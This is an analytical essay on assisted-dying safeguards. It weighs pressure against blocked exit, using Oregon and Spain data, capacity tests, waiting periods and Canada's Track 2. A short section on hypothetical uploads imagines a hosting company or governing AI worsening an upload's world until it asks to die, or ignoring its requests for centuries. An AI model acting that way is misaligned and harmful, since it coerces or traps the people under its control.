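# Protecting people from being pressured to die while keeping a real right to exit

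## Two ways a right to exit can fail

Assisted dying is medical help to die at a person's own request, whether the person or a clinician performs the last act. *Assisted dying in practice* (Scobie, Hutchings and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way in its review of fifteen jurisdictions for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank with no position on legalisation. A right to exit is a stronger claim to end one's own existence, which nobody can veto once the decision is settled. Assisted-dying laws mostly grant a weaker, conditional permission, and many of the conditions exist because a request to die can start with somebody else.

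Two invented cases show how the right can fail. In the first, a woman with a progressive paralysing illness has asked for help to die every month for a year. Her reasons stay the same, and two psychiatrists find her thinking clear. Her hospital refuses to take part, no other doctor within reach will see her, and by now she cannot travel. She lives another eight months in a condition she had said she did not want. In the second case, an 81-year-old man with heart failure has never spoken of wanting to die. His son, who manages his money and will inherit the house, starts to mention what the carers cost, and later how worn out the family is. After some weeks the man asks his doctor for an assisted death, explains his reasons well, and receives it.

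The woman's case is one of blocking, where other people prevent, delay or undo the death of someone who has made a free and competent decision. The man faced pressure, which is anything that moves a person toward death against what they would otherwise want. Pressure can be a threat, a hint, or living conditions bad enough that death seems like a relief.

A rule written to protect the man will often block the woman. Doctors cannot directly observe whether a request is free, so they go by signs, such as whether the person's account stays consistent or how a relative behaves in the room. Any rule that sorts requests by such signs will stop some free requests and miss some pressured ones. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people ask to die and 50 of them are under pressure. A check stops 80 per cent of the pressured requests and, in error, 10 per cent of the free ones, so it protects 40 people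 and blocks 95 who asked freely. A second check with the same error rates, working independently on the remaining requests, protects 8 more people and blocks about 86 more. If half of all requests came from pressure, the first check alone would protect 400 people and block 50, and few people would object to it.

Much of the disagreement over safeguards is about how common pressure is, which nobody has measured well, and how to weigh the two errors. Death is final, whereas a doctor who wrongly refuses a request can reverse the decision next month, and this is a serious argument for strictness. The argument is somewhat weaker for dying patients, who may not live another month and cannot get back the weeks they spent suffering. When British MPs rejected a bill for England and Wales in September 2026, by 286 votes to 270, the campaign group Dignity in Dying called the result a devastating blow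 to people at the end of life. Assist Us To Live, a group of disabled people with terminal illnesses, called it a victory for everyone the bill would have endangered, according to Insider.gr's *Βρετανία*.

Delay can block a person's exit even when nobody refuses the request. Scobie and colleagues report that getting a request approved in Spain usually takes 30 to 40 days, and that 152 of the people who applied in 2022, almost 30 per cent, died before approval came. Delay did not block all of them, since some probably applied in their last days, too late for even a fast procedure, and some might have changed their minds. But the figure is large enough that the time a safeguard takes should count as one of its drawbacks.

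An odder example is a French draft decree of December 2026, described in *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (Robillard, 2026). If the person wants palliative care, the assessing doctor contacts specialist teams. If the person cannot get that care, the assisted-dying procedure closes. The apparent purpose is decent, since a shortage of palliative care should not push anyone toward dying. But the person is then refused an assisted death because of that shortage, and is left with neither.

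Protecting people from pressure does not have to make exit harder. An assessor who talks to the patient alone may learn of a threat, and the conversation places almost no burden on a patient who faces none. More staff on a reviewing body can shorten the wait and improve the scrutiny. Decent home care removes a reason for wanting to die without restricting people who still want to. These measures cost money, which is one reason legislators so often add paperwork or lengthen the waiting period instead.

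### Capacity and voluntariness

Before an assisted death, someone has to judge whether the patient has capacity, the ability to make the decision. The usual criteria come from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who in 1988 sorted the standards for consent to medical treatment into four abilities.

Understanding means that the patient can take in the diagnosis, the likely course of the illness and the alternatives, and can explain them in her own words. Appreciation means that she accepts that these facts apply to her. A severely depressed patient may understand that most people with her condition respond to treatment but fail to appreciate it, because she is certain that nothing could work for her. Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in light of what she cares about. A patient who can do this may still reach a conclusion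 that her doctor would not. The remaining ability is to express a choice, by speech or any other means, and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A man who can no longer manage his bank account may still be able to decide about an operation. In assisted dying, illness can take capacity away between the request and the death. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* reports that the French law requires the patient to be able to express an informed choice up to the last moment. This protects people who have changed their minds, but it also excludes people with dementia who have not. Some other jurisdictions accept advance directives, which *Barriers and Safeguards* (2026), a Note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes as written statements by competent patients that authorise an assisted death at a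 later date, when they may have lost capacity. In Belgium, doctors acted on an advance declaration in only six cases in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Parlons fin de vie's *Euthanasie, suicide assisté* (2026), an overview from the French national centre on end-of-life care.

A person can have all four abilities and still be carrying out someone else's will. Threats depend on these abilities. A woman whose husband threatens her has to understand the threat, see that it applies to her, work out that giving in is the lesser harm, and announce her decision. A doctor who tested only her capacity would pass her. Voluntariness, the condition that the decision is the person's own and not the product of coercion or manipulation, therefore needs its own test. *People Who Choose to End Their Lives* (Chamie, 2026) lists both decision-making capacity and a voluntary, informed request among the usual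 requirements for applicants. AP reports that patients in the United States have to be able to understand and to make a voluntary decision.

A doctor can learn most of what there is to know about a patient's capacity by talking to the patient, but to judge voluntariness the doctor needs to know who drives the patient to appointments, who controls the money, who gains from the death and what happens at home after the visit. A short clinic interview reveals little of this, and a patient who is afraid of a relative has good reason to hide it.

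### Kinds of pressure

Coercion is pressure by threats or force from an identifiable person or body. A daughter who threatens to evict her mother unless the mother applies for an assisted death is coercing her. Undue influence is using someone's trust or dependence to steer their decision, and it needs no threat. The son of the man with heart failure comes close to it, and he would be a clear case if he had also kept the rest of the family away and told his father every evening that a loving parent would know when to go. The difference between ordinary family talk and undue influence is one of degree. A son may say truthfully that he is exhausted, and his father may give that weight because he loves him, without either of them doing anything wrong.

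Structural pressure comes from circumstances such as poverty, missing care or prejudice, so there is no single person to prosecute. For example, a disabled woman might lose her night-time carer, fail to find a flat she can move around in, and ask to die, though she would drop the request if she got either a carer or a suitable flat. Her case is especially hard because her request may be perfectly lucid. Many disability-rights critics hold that a choice between neglect and death is not free, and that a state which offers death more readily than care shows how little it values the person's life. Supporters of assisted dying can answer that refusing her request leaves her in the same flat without a night-time carer and takes away the one option she asked for. Both points are sound, and assessing the woman herself cannot settle which should prevail, because the fault lies in her circumstances.

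Critics also worry about people who have not asked for assisted death. CBS News' *Illinois becomes first Midwest state to allow medically assisted death* reports that Ebony Payne, a quadriplegic disability advocate in Chicago who joined a lawsuit against the new Illinois law, argues that it puts disabled people in danger. In the same report, Jessica Kaan, a doctor who has helped hundreds of patients with assisted dying, describes patients who are comforted by having the option even if they might never use it.

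### The usual safeguards

Legislators have mostly drawn on the same short stock of safeguards.

- Eligibility limits restrict assisted dying to certain people, in most of the US states that allow it to those with less than six months to live, and they exclude everybody else however settled the wish.
- Repeated requests, often including a written one before an independent witness, screen out a wish that comes and goes.
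- Waiting periods give the person time to reconsider; the French one lasts at least two days after the doctor's decision.
- A second assessor, usually another clinician, examines the case afresh, so that a single doctor's mistake does not decide it.
- Prior review is an independent check that the request must pass before the death, as in Spain, where a doctor and a lawyer from a regional commission examine each one.
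- Review after death is an independent check of the file once the person has died, the system in the Netherlands and Belgium.
- Criminal penalties deter people from coercing a patient or helping outside the rules, and in Switzerland the penal code punishes assistance with suicide where the helper's motives are selfish.

Many laws add rules for particular people. In France, the doctor who handles the request may not be the patient's spouse, relative or heir. SeniorActu's *Selon la loi, l'aide à mourir compte comme une fin de vie* (2026) traces this rule to the law's fifth article. Ordinarily, only the patient can contest the doctor's decision in court, and only if it is a refusal. If the patient is an adult under guardianship, however, the guardian has two days to challenge the decision before a judge, and the challenge suspends the whole procedure. A conscientious guardian could use that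 power to stop a death that a relative had engineered, but one who simply disapproved could use it to delay a death the patient had freely chosen.

Prior review differs from review after death mainly because it can stop a death if the commission finds a problem, though it makes every applicant wait. A committee that reads the file afterwards causes no delay, but it can reduce pressure only through its influence on doctors, who know that colleagues and perhaps a prosecutor will look at the case. Scobie and colleagues report that Dutch committees found 44 cases between 2017 and 2022, or 0.1 per cent, that fell short of the legal criteria, and the Belgian commission has referred one case to prosecutors since 2002. Supporters can fairly read such numbers as a sign of careful practice, but the numbers are weaker evidence about pressure because the committees work largely from the doctor's records,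 which leave out any threat the doctor didn't notice. The Dutch committees also have more staff, with a secretariat of 25 people, while the Belgian commission has two secretariat staff and mostly unpaid members.

### Where assisted dying is legal

At the end of 2026, six European countries have assisted-dying laws in use: Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Austria and Spain. This is Parlons fin de vie's count as of 20 July 2026. Portugal passed a law in 2023 but has not applied it because its constitutional court objected to parts of the text. Outside Europe, the centre's overview also covers Canada, Colombia, New Zealand and Uruguay, which legalised assisted dying in October 2025, bringing the total to ten countries. Australia's states and territories have all passed their own laws. In the United States, assisted dying is legal in thirteen states and the District of Columbia,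 with New York and Illinois the latest to join, in August and September 2026.

France promulgated its assisted dying law in August 2026, and the health minister says it will apply from January 2027, according to Blick's *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*. The Isle of Man and Jersey have also adopted laws, though Jersey's was not in force in July. Slovenian voters, however, rejected legalisation in November 2025, as did the Scottish Parliament in March 2026. A bill for England and Wales stalled in the House of Lords in April, and the Commons voted down its successor on 11 September, according to Euronews' *UK Parliament votes down assisted dying bill in England and Wales* (2026).

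Counts of the places where assisted dying is legal vary because sources differ on what qualifies as legal. *Assisted dying laws multiply*, a blog post by Nugent (2026), counts court rulings as well as statutes and includes Germany, Italy and Ecuador. Scobie and colleagues leave out Germany and Italy because the legal position there was unclear.

Use of assisted dying varies far more than the wording of the laws would suggest. Assisted deaths made up about 6 per cent of all deaths in the Netherlands in 2025 and 4 per cent in Belgium, against 0.1 per cent in Spain in 2024. These figures cannot show whether Spain's rate is lower because its prior review blocks requests, because its law dates only from 2021, about twenty years after the other two, or because fewer people there want an assisted death.

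### Uploads and very long lives

An upload is a hypothetical person whose mind runs as software copied from a human brain. To make one, engineers would have to record a brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works, then run the resulting model on a computer. Nobody has done this, and nobody knows how much detail would be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied.

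Writers on life extension came to the right to exit through the concern that exit could be blocked. Gizmodo's *Why You Should Fight For Your Right to Die*, an essay by a supporter of radical life extension, describes a future in which people have lived for some 500 years and no longer want to live. If medicine had abolished ageing and today's restrictions on assisted dying still stood, the state would in effect compel them to live indefinitely. At present, people who are refused assisted dying eventually die anyway. The paralysed woman's wait ended after eight months because her illness killed her, but death would not come by default to an upload or a person who did not age.

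The essay also considers pressure but dismisses it rather quickly. In response to critics who fear that family and friends will coerce the terminally ill, it cites Dutch studies that found no slide toward killing without consent, and figures from Washington State, where only 255 people obtained a prescription in almost three years under the law. The low number shows that patients were not rushing to die, but not whether a relative was behind any of the 255 requests. It also comes from patients whose homes, doctors and families were at least partly independent of one another.

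An upload might have no one around it who is independent of its controller, meaning whoever governs its living conditions and access to exit. The nearest present-day example of a controller is a prison, which runs the cell and also decides whether a doctor may come. A company or governing AI that hosted an upload could control far more, including its surroundings, whom it met, how fast it ran, and whether it ran at all. To save on running costs, the host could make the upload's world a little worse each week until it asked to stop. If the host profited from the upload's work, it could instead ignore such a request for centuries, or restore the upload to a state saved before it had asked.

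## Oregon's two doctors, waiting period and final act by the patient

Oregon was the first US state to legalise assisted dying. Its voters passed the Death with Dignity Act in 1994 and, after a court injunction delayed it, backed it again in 1997, when it took effect. Lawmakers in other states have used it as a model, and Oregon's health agency publishes figures on it every year, so researchers have an unusually long record to argue over. A dying patient in Oregon usually lives at home, and the doctors and witnesses who handle her request mostly have no power over her household, so they have some chance of noticing if someone there is pressuring her. An upload might have no such outsiders to notice, because its host could control everyone it ever dealt with.

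### One request from start to finish

*Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, the Oregon Health Authority's copy of the statute, sets out the steps a patient must follow to get an assisted death. The patient must be a capable adult with an incurable disease that will, in reasonable medical judgement, kill them within six months. Age or disability alone does not qualify anyone, whereas Canada accepts some disabled people who are not near death.

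The patient starts by asking her attending physician, the doctor mainly responsible for treating her illness, for the prescription. The doctor must decide whether she is terminally ill, capable and acting voluntarily, and must tell her about her prognosis, the medication's risks and likely result, and alternatives such as hospice care and pain control. The doctor also recommends that she tell her next of kin, but cannot refuse her request if she chooses not to. She can therefore keep the request from a relative who would try to stop her, but a daughter who knows about her brother's threats may also hear of it too late to warn anyone.

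A consulting physician then examines her and her records, and must confirm in writing that the diagnosis is right and that she is capable, informed and acting voluntarily. If either doctor suspects that depression or another psychiatric disorder is impairing her judgement, that doctor must refer her to a psychiatrist or psychologist, and nobody may write the prescription until the specialist has ruled out such impairment. Oregon does not require a panel to approve the request, which the bill for England and Wales would have required.

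She also signs a written request in front of two witnesses, who attest that, as far as they know, she is capable and nobody is coercing her. One witness must not be her relative, stand to inherit from her, or own or work at the facility where she lives or receives treatment. The other can be a relative, an heir, or an owner or employee of the facility, but not her attending physician. The son who stood to inherit his father's house could therefore have been one of his father's two witnesses.

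The patient makes a second oral request at least 15 days after the first, and the doctor must then offer her the chance to withdraw. The doctor can write the prescription once 15 days have passed since the first oral request and 48 hours since the written one. These periods can overlap, so the ordinary procedure takes at least 15 days. She needs capacity to make a request, but she can withdraw it at any time and in any manner, whatever her mental state, so a refusal counts even if she is confused. This right to withdraw protects people who waver and places almost no burden on others.

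Oregon's law voids any clause in a will or contract that would affect whether someone makes or withdraws a request, and it bars insurers from tying a policy or its price to one. Coercing or unduly influencing a patient into making a request is a Class A felony, one of the most serious grades of crime in Oregon. So is forging a request or hiding a withdrawal in order to cause the patient's death.

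The act does much less to stop patients from being blocked. Any doctor may decline to take part, and a hospital can forbid its staff to take part on its premises. A doctor who declines only has to transfer the patient's records, on request, if the patient moves to someone else. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 155 doctors wrote all of the year's prescriptions, and only five of them practised in eastern Oregon. The paralysed woman whose hospital refused to help would have had the same trouble in Oregon.

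The patient has to take the medication herself, since the act does not authorise anyone else to end her life. Doctors wrote prescriptions for 637 people in 2025. Of these, 358 died after taking the medication and 100 died of their illness without taking it, while the agency did not yet know what the other 179 had done. Since the law took effect, 67 per cent of people with a prescription have used it. Because the patient performs the final act, she can change her mind up to the last moment without anyone's cooperation. Some of the 100 probably did. Others may have wanted the prescription mainly as a comfort, as Kaan's patients in Illinois did, or may have become too ill to use it. The requirement can be cruel to someone with a paralysing illness, who may have to act earlier than she would like, while she still can.

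Oregon's act does not require the doctor to see the patient again after writing the prescription. Twycross (2024), a retired English palliative-care physician who doubts that a safe law is possible, counts this against the Oregon model in *Assisted dying*. The agency knew who was in the room for 310 of the people who took the medication in 2025, and 65 of those 310 had no health worker or volunteer there. The doctors' judgements can also be old by the time the patient takes the medication. Twenty-four of the people who died in 2025 had held their prescriptions for more than six months, and a relative could have started pressuring them at any point in that time.

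In 2025, 400 people died under the act, about 1 per cent of deaths in the state. Of these, 42 had prescriptions from earlier years. The total will probably rise as late reports come in. The Oregon Health Authority first reported 376 deaths for 2024, in *Aid-in-dying deaths drop while prescriptions increase, OHA report shows* (2025), and now reports 421.

Doctors report a case to the agency when they write a prescription, so all of these figures leave out patients whom every doctor turned away and patients who died during the waiting period. Nobody can use Oregon's annual reports to estimate how many people the procedure blocks.

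### What a "burden" answer can show

Critics of the act often cite the annual report's figure for people concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. In 2025, this was an end-of-life concern for 159 of the 400 people who died, or 40 per cent. Loss of autonomy was a concern for 89 per cent, pain or the fear of it for 37 per cent, and the cost of treatment for 6 per cent.

These answers come from doctors. The Oregon Health Authority requires the attending physician to fill in an interview form within ten days of the patient taking the medication or dying of something else, so the patient has usually died and cannot correct it. In half of the 2025 cases, the doctor had known the patient for four weeks or less. A doctor can also name several concerns for the same patient without ranking them, and the agency counts "don't know" as a no.

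So the 40 per cent is reasonable evidence that worry about being a burden is common among these patients, and the true share may be higher, but it tells us little about pressure. One woman's children might beg her to stay alive, though she hates having them lift and wash her. Another's might tell her every evening what her care costs. A doctor would record the same concern for both women, however much or little it affected their decisions.

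The annual report lacks two comparisons that would make the number more useful. One is with dying people who never ask for an assisted death, since many of them must also feel that they are a burden. The other is with patients who got the prescription but did not take the drugs, for whom doctors fill in the same form. If worry about being a burden were much more common among patients who took the drugs than in either group, there would be more reason to think that this worry moves people toward death.

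Even a perfect survey would not settle what it means when a patient feels like a burden. A disability-rights critic can say that a woman who has learned to see her own care as an imposition can be pressured without anyone threatening her, and that where home care is scarce, the feeling is a kind of structural pressure. A supporter can answer that people consider their families in most serious decisions, and that it would be strange to disqualify the motive only here. The critic's point is stronger where better care would have removed the worry, but the form has no question about that.

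### Judging capacity in one meeting

The psychiatric referral is the act's main protection for people whose illness has distorted their judgement. In 1996, before the act took effect, the psychiatrist Linda Ganzini and colleagues surveyed Oregon's psychiatrists. Only 6 per cent of the 321 who replied were very confident that they could adequately assess in a single evaluation whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing the judgement of a patient who asked for an assisted death. "Very confident" is a high bar, and the act allows as many consultations as the specialist needs, but a patient with a few weeks to live may only have time for one.

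Diagnosing a disorder is usually easier than working out how it affects the decision. Psychiatrists have standard interviews for diagnosing depression, but a depressed patient may have good reasons for wanting to die, and would perhaps want the same thing if she were well. In a survey of 290 American forensic psychiatrists, 58 per cent thought that major depression should automatically make a patient incompetent to choose an assisted death. BMJ's *Assisted Suicide in Oregon* (2011), a post on the blog of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues instead that depression is a reason for some suspicion but does not by itself make the request invalid. Oregon's law likewise excludes only patients whose depression impairs their judgement. This is fairer to depressed people who have thought the matter through, but doctors must still decide whether a patient's judgement is impaired, which most psychiatrists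 were not very confident they could do.

A referral also depends on one of the two doctors noticing that something is wrong. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 review for British doctors, reports that general practitioners recognised depression in only 39 per cent of their depressed patients, even after training. Cancer specialists recognised a third of mild-to-moderate cases and 13 per cent of severe ones. Someone who has decided to die can seem calm and argue well, and a doctor can easily attribute poor sleep and lost appetite to the cancer.

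*Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying* (Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha, 2008) studied 58 Oregonians who had asked a doctor for an assisted death or contacted an advocacy organisation about one. A psychologist visited them at home, gave them questionnaires on depression, anxiety and hopelessness, and conducted a standard diagnostic interview. A psychiatrist then listened to the recordings without knowing which patients had sought an assisted death, because the researchers had mixed in interviews with other terminally ill people.

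Fifteen of the 58 met the study's criteria for depression. Eighteen people later received a prescription, including three who were depressed. Those three all died under the act within two months of the interview, and none had seen a mental health professional before joining the study. One accepted treatment after joining, and a psychiatrist documented that her depression had lifted before she died. Her wish to die seems to have outlasted her depression, although she had said that depression somewhat influenced it.

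Three out of 18 is a small number to draw conclusions from. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 41 per cent, and they were not random, since only 28 per cent of the advocacy group's clients whom the researchers invited took part. The researchers also used broad criteria for depression, counting every physical symptom, including those that the cancer could explain. The three patients may have been legally eligible if their doctors had noticed the depression and judged that it was not affecting the decision.

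The study nonetheless weakens an earlier, more reassuring result. Oregon doctors had reported on 143 patients who asked for an assisted death. They described 20 per cent as depressed and said that none of these depressed patients received a prescription. Doctors seem to have withheld prescriptions from the patients they recognised as depressed, but Ganzini and colleagues found others whom doctors had missed.

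Of the 400 people who died under the act in 2025, two had been to a psychiatrist or psychologist for an evaluation. This looks low beside a study in which one in six recipients was depressed, but the figure leaves out anyone whose request ended because a specialist found their judgement impaired. It is therefore a poor measure of how often doctors refer patients for evaluation.

Ganzini and colleagues propose systematically screening patients with short questionnaires like the ones they used. This seems right to careful critics and supporters, provided that a high score leads to a proper evaluation. They also suggest giving the most weight to whether a doctor can diagnose a relevant disorder, because the disorder's influence on a request is so hard to judge. Applied strictly, this would protect more people whose wish to die might go away with treatment, but it would also block other people's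 requests. Seven of the 15 depressed participants said depression had played no part in their request, while six said it had influenced them somewhat or strongly. The seven could be wrong about themselves, as depressed people often are, but it would be hasty to assume that all of them were.

### Fifteen days

The main argument for a waiting period is that dying people's wishes fluctuate, and there is good evidence for this. In the *Lancet* in 1999, the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues reported on 168 cancer patients in palliative care who rated their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Patients' largest change within twelve hours averaged about a third of the scale, and their largest within thirty days averaged about two thirds. The ratings were correlated with depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general wellbeing, and the strongest correlate changed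 as death approached.

These averages are of each patient's largest swing, so they overstate how much ratings changed on an ordinary day. Giving a low rating on a bad evening is also very different from asking two doctors for a prescription. But the study is a strong reason not to act on a single request made on one day, especially when a patient is short of breath or newly frightened.

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues studied changes of mind over a longer period in a paper published in *JAMA* in 2000. They interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans, of whom 10.6 per cent were seriously considering an assisted death for themselves. In follow-up interviews some months later, about half of that group had changed their minds, but almost as many others had begun considering it, so the overall share remained similar.

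Supporters of long waits can fairly cite this, though it does not fit a 15-day wait very well. If half of a group changed their minds at a steady rate over four months, only about 8 per cent would do so within 15 days, and about 1 per cent within 48 hours. A wait long enough to catch most of the changes would last several months, and few people with six months to live would survive it. People who go through with a request are also probably more settled than people who say they are considering one. Ganzini and colleagues describe a study of 161 Oregon cancer patients in which 19 had a serious interest in an assisted death, two asked for a prescription and none received one. Most of the wavering may therefore happen before the 15 days begin.

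A wait protects even less against pressure from other people. A son who talks to his father every evening about the cost of the carers will still be doing so on day 16, and the father will repeat his request as consistently as someone under no pressure. The wait helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to see the father alone or to arrange the home care he thinks he cannot ask for. Oregon's procedure includes no such step in the 15 days.

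The drawback of waiting is clearest among people who ask late. California legalised assisted dying for terminally ill adults in 2016, initially with the same 15 days between oral requests. The state's health department has reported on the law since, most recently in CDPH's *End of Life Option Act Report 2025* (2026). Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care company, reported that of 379 Southern California patients who started the process in the first year, about a fifth died or became too ill before they could finish it. As with the Spanish applicants who died before approval, a faster procedure would not have helped all of them, but the wait had clearly shut out some of the people the law was meant to serve.

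Interviews in Canada support the same conclusion. Canadian law originally required a ten-day wait, which Parliament dropped in 2021 for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. Nearly all of the practitioners interviewed for *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* welcomed the change. They had often waived the wait for patients who were about to die or lose capacity, and one called it "an artificial safeguard". One participant would have kept it because it gave families time to absorb the decision and made the work somewhat less urgent for staff. The interviewees provide assisted deaths, and a clinician who had stopped doing so because of doubts about safeguards might have given a different account.

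Patients can lose access to an assisted death by losing decision-making capacity, as well as by dying before the process ends. *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity* reports interviews with 30 Canadian providers about patients who had met every requirement and then became ineligible because they could no longer consent. Providers in *Health care providers' ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* described patients who went without pain relief to keep their minds clear, and others who died earlier than they needed to because they feared missing their chance. A safeguard with these effects at least partly defeats its own purpose.

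Oregon and California both changed their waiting periods to address late requests. Since 2020, an Oregon patient whom the doctor expects to die within 15 days of the first request can skip the rest of the wait. In 2022, California cut its wait from 15 days to 48 hours for everyone. Supporters in both states gave similar reasons. They argued that a wait cannot help a patient reconsider if she dies before it ends, and that a person with ten days left loses far more from a two-week delay than someone with five months does.

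Oregon granted the exemption to 193 people in 2025, or 30 per cent of those who received prescriptions. This is the more careful of the two reforms because it keeps the wait for patients who are expected to live longer, but it relies on the doctor's forecast. Doctors tend to overestimate how long terminally ill cancer patients will live, so some people who will die in ten days do not get the exemption. The exemption also depends only on when the patient is expected to die, so a woman with a brain tumour who will probably lose capacity next week, but live for another two months, has to wait the full 15 days and may then be unable to ask again. Canadian clinicians could waive their country's wait for this reason. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have reduced certain waiting periods, but the statute as amended that year keeps the 15-day wait.

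A shorter wait leaves less time for anyone to notice pressure. For the 193 people, the two doctors may each have met a very ill patient once, within a day or two. To make up for the lost days, legislators could have required a private conversation or a call to the patient's regular nurse, neither of which would take long.

### Looking for vulnerable groups

In 1994, before Oregon's law had much of a record, a New York State task force warned that assisted dying would pose the greatest risks to people who were poor, elderly, members of a minority or without good medical care. In 1997 the US Supreme Court wrote of "the real risk of subtle coercion and undue influence". Battin, van der Heide and colleagues (2007), in *Legal physician-assisted dying in Oregon and the Netherlands*, tested these warnings against records from both places. They reasoned that if the critics were right, people in the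 groups at risk would be dying this way more often than others. They looked at ten such groups, and their Oregon data covered 292 assisted deaths from 1998 to 2006.

| Group | Evidence from Oregon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 85 and over | 10% of assisted deaths, 21% of all deaths | Lower use |
| Women | 46% of assisted deaths | No excess |
| People without insurance | 1% of assisted deaths; 16.9% of non-elderly adults in the state | No excess |
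| People with little schooling | College graduates 7.6 times as likely to use the law as people who had not finished high school | Lower use |
| Black Oregonians | None of the 292; 2.6% of the population | Lower use |
| People with AIDS | Six deaths; about 30 times the rate among people with chronic lung disease | Higher use, on small numbers |
| People disabled before their terminal illness | No record of earlier disability | No direct measure |
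| People with depression | No confirmed case among the 292; three disputed prescriptions | Uncertain |

Battin and colleagues concluded that the people who used these laws tended to be comparatively privileged, and later data fit this. In *Trends in Medical Aid in Dying in Oregon and Washington*, which covers 2,558 deaths up to 2017, 95 per cent of the patients were white and 72 per cent had some college education. This is good evidence against the specific fear that doctors or insurers would steer poor and uninsured patients toward death in large numbers.

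The findings on disability and depression are much weaker. Oregon's records do not show whether a person was disabled before becoming terminally ill, so the statement that there was "no evidence of heightened risk" rests mostly on the rule that nobody qualifies through disability alone. *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws*, a 2022 reply to critics, makes the fair complaint that claims of harm to disabled people tend to be made without data, but Oregon never collected the data critics would need. A year after Battin's study, a study by Ganzini, one of Battin's co-authors, found the three depressed patients whom the doctors had missed.

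In *Legal physician-assisted suicide in Oregon and The Netherlands*, Finlay and George (2011) argued that comparing social groups would miss most of the people at risk. Both are palliative-care doctors who have spoken against legalisation in Britain. They said that emotional state, personality, reaction to loss and circumstances drive people to seek an assisted death, and that these factors cut across race, sex and income.

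The objection is strongest for pressure within families. If relatives had pushed 15 of the 292 people into asking, and those 15 were as white, insured and well educated as the rest, every percentage in the table would be the same. Pressure from heirs might even be more common among the well-off, who have more to leave. Death records include the patient's age, schooling and diagnosis, but not what relatives said to the patient. Battin and colleagues can therefore show that assisted deaths are not concentrated in the groups that critics named, but not how many people were pressured.

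Battin and colleagues replied that Finlay and George "miss the point of our paper" and take up a different issue. According to Dignity in Dying's *Assisted dying debate in the Journal of Medical Ethics and beyond…*, the campaign group's summary of the exchange, Battin's team had chosen the groups that public and medical debate treated as most at risk, and did not deny that others might be worth studying. That is a reasonable defence, because opponents had made a testable claim and it failed. The team also conceded in the 2007 paper that its evidence is not conclusive, and that low use among disadvantaged people could reflect either safeguards that work or unequal access. If access is unequal, the same figures that calm fears about pressure are a sign that disadvantaged people are being blocked from using the law.

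Part of the dispute was about whether older people were at greater risk. Finlay and George wrote that the highest use in Oregon was among the elderly, and *Is physician-assisted suicide in Oregon as harmless as it is claimed?*, from Living and Dying Well, a group that Finlay helps to direct, says it was among people aged 65 to 84. Battin and colleagues found no heightened risk among the old. Both are correct. People aged 65 to 84 made up 58 per cent of the assisted deaths because most people who die are old, but dying people under 65 were more likely than older ones to choose an assisted death. This may since have changed, as people aged 85 and over made up 10 per cent of the assisted deaths in Battin's data and 19 per cent in 2025.

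The two sides also disputed whether use had risen fourfold. Dignity in Dying called this a misrepresentation because the share had stayed near 0.2 per cent of all deaths for three years. The agency's current table lists 16 deaths in 1998 and 65 in 2010, which is a fourfold rise, though measured from the law's first year. The share has since reached 1 per cent. Growth on that scale could come from pressure, from more doctors being willing to help, or from more people knowing about the law, and it is impossible to tell these apart from the totals alone.

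According to the blog post on the dispute, it may even be unjust to protect others by refusing people who ask freely. Legislators who do this should at least know how many people they block and how many they protect. To find out, researchers would have to follow people from their first request, including those whom doctors refuse, and interview patients and relatives separately while the patients are still alive. Oregon's agency instead checks a sample of medical records each year.

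## Canada's assisted dying for disabled people who are not near death

Since 2021, Canadian law has allowed assisted death for some people who are not dying, through what officials call Track 2. A man who has lived with paralysis for thirty years can apply in Canada, but in Oregon he would qualify only if he also had a terminal illness. A coalition of disability organisations has gone to court to end Track 2. Protecting applicants is harder on this track than in Oregon, because they may have decades left to live and because bad housing or missing care can account for much of a wish to die.

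### From the Truchon ruling to Track 2

The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the country's total ban on assisted dying in 2015, and Parliament legalised it the next year as medical assistance in dying, or MAID. At first, only people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable" could receive it. Critics thought this limit was essential, while advocates such as the law professor Jocelyn Downie thought it was narrower than the court had intended, according to CityNews' *Canada's MAID laws on 'a collision course' as Parliament awaits legal challenges* (2026).

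Two disabled people from Montreal, neither of them close enough to death to qualify, challenged the limit. Jean Truchon, who was born with cerebral palsy, had lived on his own until he lost the use of his one working arm and had to move into an institution. Nicole Gladu had post-polio syndrome, which was gradually weakening her.

Christine Baudouin, a judge of the Quebec Superior Court, ruled for them in September 2019. The federal government had defended the limit as a way to protect vulnerable people. Baudouin accepted that aim but found that the limit also shut out people who were capable, determined and under no pressure. She held that it violated the rights to life, liberty and security of the person (section 7) and to equality (section 15) in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In her view, assessors should judge each applicant's vulnerability individually, and the law should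 not presume that Truchon was vulnerable because he was disabled.

This reasoning fits Truchon well, because a long trial gave him the chance to show that the wish was his own. An ordinary applicant has some conversations with two clinicians, who may never see where she lives. Whether individual assessment can be the safeguard Baudouin relied on depends on how much those clinicians find out. The federal government did not appeal, so no higher court tested her reasoning. In March 2021, Parliament removed the limit for the whole country.

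### What the law adds for people who are not dying

Applicants on either track must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability and be in an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability. They must also be suffering intolerably, with no treatment or other relief available that they themselves consider acceptable. Disability alone is not enough. Dutch law is stricter about relief, because the doctor must also be convinced that the patient has no reasonable alternative.

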